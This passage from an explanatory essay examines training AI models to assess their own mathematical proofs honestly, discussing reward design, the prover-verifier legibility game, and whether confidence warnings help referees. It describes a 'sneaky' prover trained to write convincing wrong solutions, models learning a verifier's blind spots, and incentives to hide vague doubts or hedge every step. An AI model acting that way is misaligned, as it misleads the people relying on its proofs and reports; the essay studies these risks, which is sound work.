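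| Failure | 0 | Up to 0.24 |

When a proof fails, admitting the failure earns the model up to 0.24, and claiming the proof is correct earns nothing. But the model has to write its evaluation without knowing the verdict. The evaluation affects only its own 24% of the score, not the part given for the proof. If the model gives the proof a 30% chance of passing, calling it correct earns an average of 0.3 × 0.24 ≈ 0.07 for the evaluation, and calling it a failure earns up to 0.7 × 0.24 ≈ 0.17.

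The higher figure requires the model to name the actual fault. If the model suspects a fault but can't find it, confessing earns a much smaller reward, and claiming success may earn more. The reward therefore encourages specific objections but can discourage the model from reporting vague doubts, which a referee might also want to know about. It also doesn't encourage graded confidence, since a model that is 30% sure of its proof does better by calling it a failure than by reporting 30%.

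The model's self-assessments did contain information about the quality of its proofs. The model made 32 separate attempts at each of 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, with up to seven rounds of revision. The proofs it rated highest scored significantly better than its average attempt. Shao and colleagues also report that when the model did not fully solve a contest problem, it typically identified real faults in its own proof, though they don't say how often.

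The scores on the shortlist problems came from the team's own verifier. The training rewards agreement with such a verifier, so it rewards honesty about correctness only as far as the verifier is right. If the verifier misses a certain kind of error, the model can learn to miss it too, and will then report that a proof containing it has no gaps. Shao and colleagues also did not test whether readers catch more errors when they have the model's evaluation.

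### Training proofs to be easy to check

An earlier project, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), did test readers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write solutions that others could check. They used school mathematics problems and models of the GPT-4 generation, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers first trained a model, the prover, solely to get correct answers. It got better at the problems, but it began solving each one in several ways at once, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The contractors were slower and less accurate on solutions the prover wrote after this training than on those it wrote before.

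The alternative was a game in several rounds. In each round, the researchers trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and then trained the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, the prover was rewarded most for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that did. The researchers also trained the next verifier on the sneaky solutions, so tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers tended to stop working.

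Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as they had judged the model's solutions before training, although the model now solved more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for right answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that a model could avoid this shortfall by working out the answer in private and then writing a separate proof for the reader.

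In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training against a weak judge made wrong answers harder to catch. In the prover-verifier experiment, the verifier kept improving, and the prover had to be right as well as convincing. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, but one a tenth of that size made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't keep improving.

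The game changes how a solution is set out, which may help a reader more than changes in tone. But spending 45 seconds on a school problem is very different from spending nine hours on a research paper, and what is easy for a small verifier to check may not be easy for a specialist.

A prover like the sneaky one could write the convincing but wrong proofs needed to measure how often mathematicians miss errors. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds, and the contractors caught fewer of them, though this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

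### How good warnings could still mislead

If models learn to flag their doubts reliably, readers may stop checking the steps that carry no warning. The errors that remain will then be the ones the model was confident about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that referees would catch 60 of 100 false steps without any warnings. With warnings, they catch 90% of the false steps that carry one but only 30% of the others, which they check less carefully. If the warnings cover 70 of the 100 false steps, referees catch 63 + 9 = 72, more than they would without warnings. If the warnings cover only 40, referees catch 36 + 18 = 54, which is fewer. With these numbers, warnings help only if they cover more than 50 of the false steps.

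Whether warnings help therefore depends on how many errors they cover and how much less carefully readers check the steps without one. The best evidence that warnings can help overall is the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians did better with a traffic light beside each AI recommendation. But half the cases in that trial contained a deliberate error. Errors are much rarer in a good AI proof, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. An editor could counter this by asking referees to check a few randomly chosen steps that have no warning, which would also show how reliably the absence of a warning indicates a correct step.

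A model could also protect itself by hedging every step. If "probably" appears equally often in true and false steps, it doesn't help readers tell them apart, just as universal confidence doesn't. Readers may discount the hedges, as Japanese readers seem to have done in the study by Rathi and colleagues. When Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges according to an AI's own uncertainty, people became worse at telling right moves from wrong ones.

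RLCR discourages needless hedging. A model that is 95% sure but states 50% confidence gets an average reward of 0.70 instead of 0.90. RLCR also rewards a model for stating different confidence in answers that have different chances of being right. Suppose half its answers have a 95% chance of being right and half have a 45% chance. Stating 70% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets an average reward of 0.49, but stating the right figure for each half gets 0.55. However, the reward can't give the model the ability to tell the two halves apart.

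A single score for a whole proof, such as "70% likely to be correct", may help an editor decide which paper to send out first, but it doesn't show the referee where to look. In the experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, hedges helped only when they were in the right places.

Scores for each step would show where the doubt lies, but they have to be very fine-grained. If a proof has 100 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has a 37% chance. At 99.9% for each step, it has a 90% chance. When He and colleagues examined a model trained with RLCR, every confidence it stated was a multiple of 0.1. For either of these proofs, the closest scores such a model could give each step are 0.9 and 1.0. Scoring every step 0.9 would imply that the whole proof had almost no chance of being right.

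A short list of the most doubtful steps, with a reason for each, avoids this problem because the model only has to rank its doubts, not measure them exactly. The model could also vary how much it explains. Ibrahim and colleagues mention systems that explain the alternatives when an AI's confidence is low and only its preferred answer when confidence is high. In a proof, the model could write out doubtful steps at length and keep routine ones brief. Readers would then regain one of the cues that Tao says human authors leave at the hard steps, without having to interpret hedges or numbers.
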